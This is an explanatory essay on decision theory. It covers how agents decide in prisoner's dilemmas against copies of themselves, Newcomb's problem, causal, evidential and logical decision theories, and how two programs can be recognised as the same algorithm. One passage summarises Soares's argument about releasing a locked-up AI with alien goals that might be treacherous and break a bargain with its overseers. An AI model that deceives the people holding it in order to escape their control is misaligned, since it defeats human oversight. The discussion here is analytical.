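# Cooperation between decision-theoretic agents with different utility functions, and how they recognise one another as similar

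## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself

Decision theory studies which act an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory extends this question to several agents whose results depend on each other's choices. In most of game theory, an agent treats the other players' choices as facts to predict and respond to. Since the late 1960s, though, some work in philosophy, and later in computer science, has started from the observation that when two agents decide in the same way, one agent's choice is informative about the other's. Some authors conclude that sufficiently similar agents should cooperate even if neither can reward, punish or contact the other. They usually test the idea on the prisoner's dilemma, using the most favourable opponent, an exact copy of the player.

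### The game and its payoffs

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of the two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. Only the structure matters, so staying silent is given the neutral name "cooperate" and confessing is called "defect". Each player moves only once, without seeing the other's move, so neither can retaliate. Each entry in the table lists the player's payoff first, then the other player's.

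| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are utilities. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agent's choices. So one player's 3 need not represent the same amount of satisfaction as the other's 3, and the dilemma doesn't depend on comparing them.

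The payoffs also include everything a player cares about, not just money or years in prison. If a prisoner felt loyal to an accomplice, that loyalty would already be in the payoffs, and the game might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky keeps such feelings out by imagining two charities, each convinced that its own mission matters more. Each knows something damaging about the other, and each meets privately with a philanthropist who will divide funds between them.

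The argument for defecting is that it yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. Because it is better in both cases, defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating. The same holds for the other player, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone.

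A player can apply the dominance argument knowing its own payoffs and nothing about the other player. When the player does know something about the other, the question is whether ignoring that information is a strength of the argument or an oversight.

### The same game against a copy

Suppose the player learns that its opponent is an exact copy. The copy has the same decision procedure, which is the rule that turns an agent's utility function, beliefs and situation into an action. It has the same beliefs, it sits in an identical room, and it faces the same payoffs. Assume for now that the procedure involves no chance. The argument for cooperating then runs as follows:

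1. The copy runs the same procedure on the same inputs, so it will make the same choice as the player.
2. The outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects therefore cannot occur.
3. That leaves mutual cooperation, worth 3 to the player, and mutual defection, worth 1.
4. The player prefers 3 to 1 and should cooperate.

The best-known defence of this reasoning comes from Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, which reprints a magazine column of June 1983. Hofstadter wanted the conclusion to hold for people who are equally rational but not copies of each other. He compared them to two schoolchildren in distant counties who each divide 507 by 13. Both should get 39 without communicating, because arithmetic is the same everywhere. If reasoning also settles what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, all rational players will reach the same answer, so each can ask which common answer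 is better for itself. Hofstadter called players *superrational* when they reason like this, expect the others to do so, and expect the others to expect it of them.

It makes no difference to a superrational player if the others' answers are already sealed in envelopes. When she switches from "defect" to "cooperate", she changes her belief about what the envelopes contain, but not the contents themselves. In the same way, a pupil who corrects a mistake in long division revises her view of what the rest of the class wrote.

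Hofstadter tried the idea on twenty friends by letter. Each sent in a single move, which was played against all nineteen others. Each pairing paid both players $3 if they cooperated and $1 if they defected, and a player who defected against a cooperator got $5. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Fourteen people defected and six cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15, less than if everyone had defected. Some of the six cooperated for reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector.

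Twenty letters are evidence against the assumption that bright people facing the same problem will choose alike, though they cannot refute a standard for ideal reasoners. An exact copy avoids this difficulty because its sameness comes from the copying and does not depend on there being only one rational choice.

Letting the copies choose at random also makes little difference. If both cooperate with the same probability p and choose independently, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 2p under the payoffs above, which is highest when both always cooperate (p = 1). Two runs of one language model come close to this case. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, the model and its copy have the same weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the same prompt, so they have effectively the same probability of cooperating.

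Defenders of defection reply to the cooperative argument with the dominance argument again, and they can accept that the copy will choose alike. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, held that a player should defect however similar the two players are and however certain they are of deciding alike. The copy is in another room, and nothing the player does now affects whether it cooperates or defects. In either case, the player gains 1 by defecting. Several of Hofstadter's friends reasoned the same way. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep wanting to cooperate but could not find a justification, since his choice would not affect anyone else's.

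Lewis could accept steps 1 to 3 and reject step 4. On his view, when the player works out what it would have gained by acting otherwise, it should not ignore mixed outcomes just because they will not occur.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers had already met this clash in a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone. Yet agents who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with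 $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

Steven Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoner's dilemma as a "symmetricized" version of Newcomb's problem. He assumed that both players were predictable, with one as leader and the other as follower, and proposed a resolution of the dilemma based on their mutual predictability.

Lewis went further and argued that the two problems are the same. He removes details from Newcomb's story one at a time. The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on the result of some process that could be used to predict the choice. The most obvious such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of the situation. Another person in the same predicament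 is already a replica, though perhaps a poor one. So "I get my million if the predictor expects me to leave the thousand" becomes "I get my million if you leave your thousand", which makes the problem a prisoner's dilemma.

The payoffs used here match Lewis's description. Defecting means taking 1 for oneself, and cooperating means leaving that 1, which gives the other player 3. All four cells of the table follow from this. Lewis also calculated how reliable the replica has to be before the two ways of reasoning lead to different choices. For these payoffs, his formula gives an average reliability of two-thirds, so imperfect copies can raise the problem too.

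Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have disputed Lewis's claim that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, arguing that the two puzzles differ in important ways. Céspedes (2013) defended Lewis against Bermúdez in *There are replicas and replicas*. The disagreement matters little for an exact copy, because the arguments for cooperating and for defecting both apply to that case directly, without reference to Newcomb's problem.

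### What each decision theory holds fixed

Nearly all decision theorists agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability given the act. They disagree about what "given the act" means.

Under **causal decision theory**, the player chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause, including the copy's choice. If the player thinks the copy will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 4q + (1 − q) = 3q + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more for every value of q, so the player defects.

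**Evidential decision theory** tells the agent to choose the act that would be the best news. The player uses the probability that the copy cooperates given the player's own act, which for an exact copy is 1 if the player cooperates and 0 if the player defects. Cooperating therefore has an expected utility of 3 and defecting 1, so the player cooperates. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a psychological twin is auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a sign of a good result but does not cause it.

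**Logical decision theories**, a newer family, include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. Yudkowsky describes their common principle as choosing as if one controlled the output of one's own decision algorithm. The player holds fixed that the same algorithm runs in both rooms, and compares a world in which it outputs "cooperate" with one in which it outputs "defect". The totals are again 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Arbital's dialogue *An Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Everyone Else* compares a causal decision theorist facing a copy to a pocket calculator on Mars that imagines it could answer 5 to "2 + 2" while all other calculators still answer 4.

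| Decision theory | What the player holds fixed | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth | Choice against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | The copy's choice | 3q | 3q + 1 | Defect |
| Evidential | How its own act and the copy's act go together as evidence | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Logical | That one algorithm settles both choices | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |

Evidential and logical theories agree about copies for different reasons, and they disagree in other cases. Yudkowsky gives the example of a parasite that makes infected people fonder of cats. Someone meets a cat that a vet has certified free of the parasite. Petting it cannot cause an infection, but wanting to pet it is evidence of already having one. An agent who only tries to avoid bad news leaves the cat alone. A causal decision theorist pets it, and so should a logical one, since the parasite does not run the agent's decision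 algorithm.

Arbital recommends cooperation only when both players follow a logical decision theory and this is common knowledge between them. Cooperating with a causal decision theorist, who defects regardless, would bring a payoff of 0.

### Why the dispute continues

Defenders of cooperation point out that players who follow evidential or logical decision theory get 3 each against their copies, while causal decision theorists get 1 each. Causal decision theorists answer the parallel argument about Newcomb's problem by saying that the set-up rewards irrationality. The same reply for copies would be that each cooperator does well because it happens to face another cooperator, and would have done better still by defecting.

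A player who faces an exact copy cannot defect while the copy cooperates, because the copy makes the same move. This casts doubt on the claim that a player who cooperated would have done better by defecting. Leslie (1991) pressed this point with the example of a perfect double in another part of the universe. If he throws a stone, his double must throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" because no influence travels between the two, but he thought it was as good as real causing for making sure that something gets done. Causal decision theorists are not persuaded, because they had already granted that the moves are certain to match. They hold that even a perfectly accurate prediction leaves the copy's move, or the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem, outside the agent's influence.

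Causal decision theorists can accept that an agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem may have good causal reasons to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even if taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. This reasoning matters more in practice when the players are programs that read each other's code, because the choice of program then affects what the opponent does.

Decades of increasingly technical work have not settled the argument, and each view still has committed supporters, according to the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dilemma. The logical theories have had less academic scrutiny than the other two. Yudkowsky conceded in his overview, last updated in 2019, that most people had never heard of them.

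The case for cooperating with a copy assumes two favourable conditions. The first is that the copy wants what the player wants, in the sense that each is after its own payoff in the same table. If Yudkowsky's two charities have an identical way of deciding but different missions, it is no longer obvious that "the copy will choose as I do" is true, or even what choosing alike would mean. The second condition is that the player has been told it faces a copy. A real agent would have to find that out, and would have to know which similarities matter. Lewis remarked that two prisoners may be alike because both are rational, or because both are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. The case therefore leaves open what an agent should do when the other shares its way of deciding but not its goals, and how it could tell that the other is similar enough.

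## The same procedure with different goals

One can write a decision procedure as a function D that takes an agent's utility function U and its situation s and returns an act, D(U, s). The situation includes everything the agent knows about the game and the other player. Exact copies have the same U and the same s, so D returns the same act for both. Two agents with different goals run the same D on different inputs, and a function often returns different outputs for different inputs. Sharing a procedure is therefore not enough to show that two agents will choose alike, because something also has to connect their inputs.

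### Paperclips and staples

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game between players who care about entirely different things. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure. The other player is a paperclip maximiser, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe, and it can turn substance S into paperclips. The two sides must work together to produce the substance, but each gets one chance to seize an extra share, which destroys some of the total. If neither side does this, humanity saves 2 billion lives and the maximiser gains 2 paperclips. If both do, the results are 1 billion lives and 1 paperclip. If only one does, it gets 3 billion lives or 3 paperclips, and the other side gets nothing.

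Yudkowsky chose these numbers to make readers indignant at trading a billion lives for a couple of paperclips. Like his example of the two charities, the set-up leaves readers with no sympathy for the other player, so they really prefer to defect while the other player cooperates. Both sides still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Humans presumably don't decide in the way a paperclip maximiser does, so Yudkowsky's players may differ in their procedures as well as their goals. To isolate the difference in goals, suppose that a staple maximiser takes humanity's place, and that it has the same design as the paperclip maximiser except for its utility function. With the standard payoffs, the game looks like this:

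| | The staple maximiser cooperates | The staple maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The paperclip maximiser cooperates** | 3 paperclips, 3 staples | 0 paperclips, 4 staples |
| **The paperclip maximiser defects** | 4 paperclips, 0 staples | 1 paperclip, 1 staple |

Neither agent would give up a single unit of its own product for any quantity of the other's. To cooperate, one agent leaves alone some material that it could have made into paperclips, and the other leaves alone some that it could have made into staples. These are different physical acts, so "the other agent will do what I do" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which acts count as the same.

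Two agents with different goals may have to take different physical actions to cooperate, as an example in the wiki entry *True Prisoner's Dilemma* shows. Two doctors face an epidemic. The first is convinced that it is malaria, and the second that it is bird flu. Each has $50,000 to spend with a different supplier. The first doctor's supplier charges $200 per unit of malaria medicine and $100 per unit of bird-flu medicine, and the second doctor's supplier charges the reverse. If each doctor orders the medicine that the other believes in, the village gets 500 units of each. If each orders the medicine that he believes in himself, it gets 250 units of each. So the first doctor cooperates by ordering bird-flu medicine, and the second by ordering malaria medicine. If both ordered malaria medicine, the first would be defecting and the second cooperating, even though their physical actions were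 the same. Both doctors want to cure the patients, but their different beliefs are enough to create the dilemma.

### Relabelling the game

The post *Decision theory paradox* considers agents that follow timeless decision theory and care only about the number of their own children. It claims that two such agents with "isomorphic" algorithms should cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma even if their utility functions differ. In a comment, Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to discussions of these theories, asked what "isomorphic" meant and how the agents would find out that their algorithms were isomorphic. He added that the agents can expect each other to behave the same way only if swapping their places in the game, and at the same time their places in the utility functions, leaves the game unchanged.

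The table above shows why both swaps are necessary. Suppose the two agents trade seats, but each keeps its own goal. The staple maximiser now chooses the row. It gets 3 staples by cooperating and 0 by defecting if the other agent cooperates, and 4 by cooperating and 1 by defecting if the other agent defects. Cooperating is better for it either way, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Swapping "paperclip" and "staple" in both the utility functions and the payoffs restores the original game. A swap of players, actions and utility functions that leaves the game unchanged is called a *relabelling symmetry*.

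Game theorists formalise this idea as a symmetry of a game. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) defines a symmetry, or automorphism, as an isomorphism from a game to itself, and uses the prisoner's dilemma as an example. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) allows one player's actions to correspond to differently named actions of another, which the doctors' case requires. It also gives a method for finding all of a game's symmetries, but the running time can grow exponentially with the number of actions. A symmetry is easy to spot when each player has two actions, but finding one in a larger game could take substantial computation.

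Write r for the relabelling. The argument for cooperation between the two maximisers then runs as follows:

1. Applying r to the paperclip maximiser's utility function and situation gives the staple maximiser's utility function and situation.
2. The shared procedure D pays no attention to names. If r renames everything in the inputs, the output is the same act under its new name: D(rU, rs) = r(D(U, s)).
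3. The staple maximiser's act is therefore the counterpart of the paperclip maximiser's act. Either both cooperate or both defect.
4. The paperclip maximiser prefers 3 paperclips to 1, and the staple maximiser prefers 3 staples to 1. Both should cooperate.

The first three steps establish only that the acts match. Two causal decision theorists could also satisfy them, and both would defect. Lewis rejected step 4 for exact copies, and it is just as contested here. The relabelling shows that the argument need not be weaker for agents with different goals than for exact copies.

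Step 2 is a substantive assumption about D. A procedure would violate it by taking the alphabetically first option in close decisions, or by having a special rule about staples. A procedure that uses random numbers can satisfy it if the probabilities match, although the agents may then act differently on a particular occasion.

In the prisoner's dilemma, only one way of pairing the two agents' acts preserves the game. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection have different payoffs, so no symmetry can pair one agent's "cooperate" with the other's "defect". Other games allow more than one pairing. Suppose two agents want to meet and can each go to the left room or the right room. Pairing left with left and pairing left with right both preserve the game, so neither agent can infer where to go from knowing that the other will make the "corresponding" choice.

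*Superrational types* (2018) handles the problem by restricting superrationality to symmetric games, noting that in other games players may feel very differently about the consequences of actions that happen to share a name. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) instead tries to extend superrational reasoning to games without symmetry.

### Identical code, different ends

Two agents can also have identical code and different goals. In *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility*, Skalse (2018) imagines two copies of an agent in the same environment, with a goal such as "gain resources". Each copy tries to bring resources under its own control, so they push the world towards different states. If a utility function assigns numbers to states of the world, the copies are optimising different utility functions.

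Robert Miles, replying to Skalse, traced the difference to words such as "me" in the code. "Maximise the resources that I control" doesn't assign numbers to states of the world until someone specifies which agent "I" refers to. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of two clones, Alice and Bob, who end up fighting over dollars because each wants them in their own wallet. According to Linda Linsefors, the same happens with two agents that learn from rewards, because their reward signals are physically separate.

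Even exact copies, the case most writers start from, must want different outcomes to be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy most prefers the outcome in which it defects and the other cooperates. If they had the same beliefs and agreed on the utility of every outcome, their preferences could not differ in this way, and there would be no dilemma. The relabelling is easy to miss with copies because both can describe their goals using the word "me", which refers to a different player for each. It has to be stated explicitly when one player values paperclips and the other values staples.

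Skalse's example also prompted a disagreement about how long such a conflict would last. The commenter cousin_it argued that a very smart agent would rewrite itself before making any observations, when it couldn't yet know which copy it was, and would adopt a weighted sum of all the copies' utilities. Chris van Merwijk replied that an agent might need observations before it could change its code, or might not know that it had copies. He also thought that in many plausible designs, changing the utility function would require significantly changing the architecture.

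### When the stakes differ

Changing the units doesn't affect the symmetry. If the factory produced a thousand staples for every staple in the table, the staple maximiser would face payoffs of 4000, 3000, 1000 and 0, and dividing by 1000 would restore the original numbers. The larger numbers don't make staples more important than paperclips. In Yudkowsky's version of the game, one billion lives for humanity correspond to one paperclip for the maximiser. That exchange may look outrageous to a human reader, but the game is still symmetric.

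The symmetry breaks if the two agents have different ratios of benefit to cost. In the table, each agent gives up 1 by cooperating and gains 3 if the other cooperates. If the staple maximiser gives up 2 instead, its payoffs become 5 as a lone defector, 3 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 as a lone cooperator. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no change of units turns 5, 3, 2, 0 into 4, 3, 1, 0. The symmetry can also fail when the two agents receive equal quantities. If the staple maximiser valued staples by the square root of their number, then 4, 3, 1 and 0 staples would be worth 2, about 1.73, 1 and 0 to it, which is not a rescaling of the paperclip maximiser's payoffs either.

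Without the symmetry, step 1 of the argument fails. D might still output cooperation for both agents, but the relabelling no longer guarantees it. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) says that the case for superrationality breaks down when agents are not identical, or do not know that they are. Agents in unequal positions can disagree about who should get most of the gains from cooperating, and they then have to negotiate.

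In the uneven game, for example, the staple maximiser might insist on defecting with probability p while the paperclip maximiser always cooperates. On average it would get 3 + 2p staples, and the other agent would get 3 − 3p paperclips. The paperclip maximiser would still do better than under mutual defection if p is below two-thirds. In the symmetric game, a procedure that led one agent to make this demand would lead the other to make the mirror-image demand, so neither could count on the other to accept. The uneven game lacks the symmetry that discourages such demands. Nesov had a similar worry about timeless decision theory. He expected that in some cases its agents should not cooperate with each other unconditionally, but settle on some other mixture of acts from which neither could gain without the other losing.

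The agents' outputs can match again if the procedure uses fewer details. Suppose D checks only whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma and whether the other agent also runs D, and cooperates if both are true. The payoffs 4, 3, 1, 0 and 5, 3, 2, 0 both pass the first test. After that test, the two agents use the same information and reach the same output.

Writers disagree about how much of the situation has to match. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* says that only the players' way of deciding about prisoner's dilemmas must be the same, and that they can differ in everything else, such as height or taste in food. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, is stricter and says that the two agents should expect similar payoffs from their options, though the colour of a button doesn't matter. Which view is right about a given pair of agents depends on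 what D takes into account. A coarse D makes matching easier, but it discards information that an agent in a stronger position could use to ask for more. It also needs a rule for when a game is too uneven to count as the same problem, and the symmetry argument doesn't supply one.

The size of the stakes can matter after all when a policy covers more than one game. A 2010 post, *The True Prisoner's Dilemma with skewed payoff matrix*, describes two games between humans and paperclip maximisers. In the first, mutual cooperation costs 2 billion lives and 2 paperclips, while a lone cooperator loses 5 billion lives or 8 paperclips. In the second, mutual cooperation costs 2 cents and 100 paperclips, and a lone cooperator loses 8 cents or 400 paperclips. A lone defector loses nothing in either game. (The post adds other harms, such as torture, which make the first game worse still for the humans.)

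If everyone cooperates in both games, the humans lose 2 billion lives and 2 cents, and the maximisers lose 102 paperclips. If the side with less at stake gives way each time, the humans lose only 8 cents and the maximisers only 8 paperclips. Both sides do better, and neither has to compare lives with paperclips, because each compares only its own losses across the two games. Some readers objected that a player who knows about only one game has no reason to believe in a second one with the stakes reversed. One reply was that an agent could adopt the policy anyway if, before learning its position, it considered itself equally likely to be on either side. The policy's value then depends on which games the agent expects to face.

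### Why this is not altruism

In step 4, the paperclip maximiser compares 3 paperclips with 1 and doesn't consider staples. The staple maximiser benefits from the result, but the paperclip maximiser would cooperate even if it were indifferent to that benefit.

Altruism would already be part of the payoffs, and it doesn't always remove the dilemma. The post *Babyeater's dilemma* describes ten civilisations on planets too far apart to interact. Each cares about what happens on all ten planets but judges it by its own values. To each civilisation, a planet is worth 10 if it is run according to that civilisation's values, 1 if it is run according to another's, and 3 if it follows a compromise strategy. If everyone follows their own values, each civilisation gets 10 + 9 = 19. If everyone compromises, each gets 30. A civilisation that compromises alone gets only 12, and one that follows its own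 values while the other nine compromise gets 37. The civilisations are still in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they all care about distant strangers, because they disagree about what is good.

One defender of compromise in the discussion described the civilisations as "different but symmetric", meaning that their values differ but each is in the same position relative to the others. On this view, a civilisation that compromises is pursuing its own total of 30. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives the same kind of reason for taking other agents' values into account, which is that doing so makes them more likely to reciprocate. It also argues that all the cooperating agents should maximise one weighted sum of their utility functions.

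The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2022 that agents with a logical decision theory cooperate out of self-interest, and that people often wrongly imagine them as friendly to one another. A paperclip maximiser with such a theory cooperates only if it expects more paperclips as a result, which requires the other player's cooperation to depend on its own. Soares gives the example of a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock cooperates whatever the maximiser does, so the maximiser defects and gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3. He makes the same point with a variant of Newcomb's problem in which someone fills the opaque box regardless of what the agent will do, so the agent takes both boxes.

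Soares allows for exceptions that depend on which opponents the agent expects to meet. Suppose 10% of them are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. Under the standard payoffs, an agent that always cooperates gets 3 on average. One that defects against rocks gets 4 from the rocks and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.3. The agent therefore does better by cooperating with rocks, because the other players' cooperation depends on it.

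Soares mainly argued against the hope that a powerful AI with alien goals would spare something for humanity as part of such a bargain. Suppose people have the AI locked up and release it because they guess there is an even chance that it will hand over half the universe later. They would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so the AI gains nothing by keeping the bargain. For the bargain to work, their decision to release this particular AI has to depend on whether it would keep its side. Soares doubted that people could understand an AI well enough for that without also being able to build one that shared their goals.

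His argument is compatible with cooperation between the paperclip and staple maximisers. If they share a name-neutral procedure and their game has a relabelling symmetry, the procedure's output determines both acts, which is the dependence he requires. But his argument rules out a broader conclusion that readers might draw from this case, that agents with a sophisticated decision theory will cooperate with anyone who is willing.

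### Can the procedure be separated from the goal?

Writing an agent as D(U, s) assumes that its utility function can be replaced without changing the rest of the agent. For a program that reads its utility function from a file, this is true by construction. *Decision theory paradox* notes that Yudkowsky's description of timeless decision theory also seems to keep the utility function separate from the agent's model of how its choice affects the world. In Newcomb's problem, the agent uses its utility function only at the end, to add up the value of the outcomes. *Decision theory paradox* concedes that the separation is less clean in the prisoner's dilemma, because there the agent also has to predict another agent whose choice depends on its own goals.

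Goals and decision procedures may be harder to separate in agents without this modular design. An agent's goals can affect which facts it learns, which options it thinks of and how long it deliberates, and over time these effects could change how it reasons. Van Merwijk gave the example of two human sociopaths who wanted to replace their goals with an average of the two. He thought they couldn't do this without significantly changing the architecture of their brains.

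Goals might also affect which decision theory an agent accepts. One participant in the *Babyeater's dilemma* discussion defended this kind of cooperation but suspected that its appeal depends partly on an agent's values. If so, even a perfectly reflective agent might care only about the causal effects of its choice. Such an agent would run a different procedure because of what it wants, so the relabelling argument would not apply to it.

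Another participant in that discussion rejected the compromise strategy for a more practical reason. Two calculators working out 678 × 987 will agree because they do exactly the same simple calculation. A civilisation's reasoning about which strategy to choose is enormously complicated, and a difference of a few bits might reverse the result. In Newcomb's problem, a powerful predictor makes sure that its model of the agent is accurate. Nobody does this for civilisations that evolved separately, and some of them might be causal decision theorists.

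This objection is strongest against procedures that draw on everything an agent knows and values, and weaker against a short rule like the coarse one above, which gives two agents fewer ways to diverge. But an agent's values could still influence whether it adopts such a rule and whether it keeps to the rule when the payoffs are uneven.

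## What makes two decision algorithms the same

The argument for cooperation between the paperclip and staple maximisers assumed that both run the same procedure D. If different people built the two agents, someone would have to check this. Computer science has several tests of whether two programs are the same, and they give different results even for a five-line program.

### One program and four variants

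Suppose the paperclip maximiser plays the prisoner's dilemma with this program:

1. Set t to 4, the payoff for defecting alone.
2. Read s, the number of times out of ten that the other player can be expected to make the same move.
3. Set c to 3 × s.
4. Set d to 1 × s + t × (10 − s).
5. If c is greater than d, output C (cooperate). Otherwise output D (defect).

Here c and d are ten times the expected payoffs from cooperating and defecting. The program outputs C when s is 7 or more, which fits the two-thirds reliability that Lewis's formula gives for these payoffs. It reasons evidentially, because it treats its own move as evidence about the other player's. (How an agent could estimate s is the subject of the next section.)

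Now consider four variants:

- The **renamed program** uses x, y and z in place of c, d and t.
- The **lookup table** does no arithmetic. It lists D for each s from 0 to 6 and C for each s from 7 to 10.
- The **staple program** belongs to the staple maximiser, which would get 5 staples by defecting alone, so it sets t to 5. It outputs C only when s is 8 or more.
- The **inverted program** does the same arithmetic as the paperclip program, but outputs D where that program outputs C, and C where it outputs D.

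A player who accepts the evidential or logical case for cooperation needs to know whether its own output settles the other program's output on the input they face, and whether the two moves will be the same. By this standard, the renamed program is as good as an exact copy. So is the staple program, except when s is 7, because the paperclip program would then cooperate alone and get 0. If s is 10 and the two programs are certain to match, both cooperate, even though their goals and payoffs differ.

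The inverted program's output depends on the same arithmetic but is always the opposite of the paperclip program's, so the two never both cooperate. Since their outputs never match, both programs should read s as 0. The paperclip program then outputs D, the inverted program outputs C, and the paperclip maximiser gets 4.

The lookup table is harder to judge because its history matters. If someone filled it in by running the paperclip program, its entries record what that program does. If the program had output D at s = 10, the table would contain a D there. But someone could also have filled it in by tossing a coin eleven times, with a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting the same letters. That table would resemble Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it, since its entries would be the same whatever the paperclip program did.

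### Comparing text, steps, outputs and structure

The strictest test requires two programs to have identical text. It is easy to apply, and programs that pass it will make the same move on the same input if they use no random numbers. CliqueBot, discussed later, uses this test. But the test rejects all four variants, including the renamed program. It also rejects any agent whose code contains a different utility function, so agents with different goals can't use it to recognise that they decide in the same way unless they store their goals separately from the code being compared.

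Bisimulation compares programs step by step. Two programs are bisimilar if their states can be paired so that paired states look alike to an observer, and any step by one program has a matching step by the other that leads to another pair. The renamed program passes, because a state in which c is 30 pairs with one in which x is 30. The lookup table fails if the observer can see each arithmetic step. If the observer sees only inputs and final outputs, and both programs always finish, the test just compares outputs.

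According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Algorithms, equivalence of*, equivalent algorithms give the same results from the same inputs, although some versions of the relation also compare the history of the computation. If only results count, the lookup table is equivalent to the paperclip program, but the staple program isn't, because it gives a different answer at s = 7.

No general method can decide whether two programs always give the same outputs. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of the function a program computes rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. "Computes the same function as the paperclip program" is such a property.

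To see why, take any program M and write a new program that runs M first and then, if M stops, runs the paperclip program. The new program computes the same function as the paperclip program only if M stops. A general test for sameness would therefore determine which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular pairs of programs, and it doesn't apply when the number of possible inputs is limited and both programs always finish. The paperclip program has eleven possible inputs, so anyone can compare it with a variant by trying them all. With 64 bits of input, there would be about 18 billion billion cases, so checking them all would be possible in principle but often impractical. Efficient methods exist for comparing some restricted kinds of program, such as deterministic finite automata, which have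 a fixed number of internal states and no other memory.

Whether two programs count as the same also depends on which inputs are compared. If the comparison covers only s = 10, a rock with "C" written on it computes the same function as the paperclip program. If it covers all eleven inputs, the staple program fails to match because of a case that the players may never encounter.

A looser test compares causal structure, representing each program as a graph of which quantities depend on which. In the paperclip program, s affects two expected payoffs, and the comparison between them determines the move. The staple program has the same graph with a different constant, which comes close to what "the same procedure with different goals" ought to mean. But the inverted program also has this graph, unless the test records how the comparison determines the move. The lookup table fails because it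 has no expected payoffs. At a coarser level of description, where s simply determines the move, the lookup table and the other variants all pass, but so does an unrelated program that cooperates whenever s is even.

| Test | Renamed program | Lookup table | Staple program | Inverted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Bisimulation, with every step visible | Same | Different | Different | Different |
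| Same outputs on all eleven inputs | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Same output at s = 10 | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Same causal graph, with expected payoffs | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| **Verdict that cooperation needs** | Same | Depends on the table's origin | Same, except at s = 7 | Different |

Each test gives the wrong result for cooperation in at least one column. The comparison at s = 10 comes closest, but it also accepts the rock.

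### Why one definition may not be enough

The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, and called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) agree, and argue that no equivalence relation captures the ordinary notion of sameness between algorithms.

Competent people disagree about whether particular algorithms are the same. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers uses repeated subtraction. The modern version uses division and takes fewer steps. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but a child who can't yet divide can carry out only the subtraction version.

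In another of their examples, which resembles the problem of different goals, one program sorts numbers into increasing order and another into decreasing order. The programs could be the same algorithm with the output presented differently, or the same algorithm applied to two different orderings. The first description fits the inverted program, while the second fits two agents that use one procedure to rank the same outcomes differently.

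The answer also depends on why someone is asking. A programmer with little memory may count two programs as different because one needs more space, while a mathematician who wants the underlying idea for a proof may ignore that difference. Even renaming variables can matter. Blass and colleagues imagine a program with variable names as long as *War and Peace*, which could crash the software that reads it. Gurevich and Huggins had already argued in *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder* (1998) that the right notion of equivalence depends on the observer.

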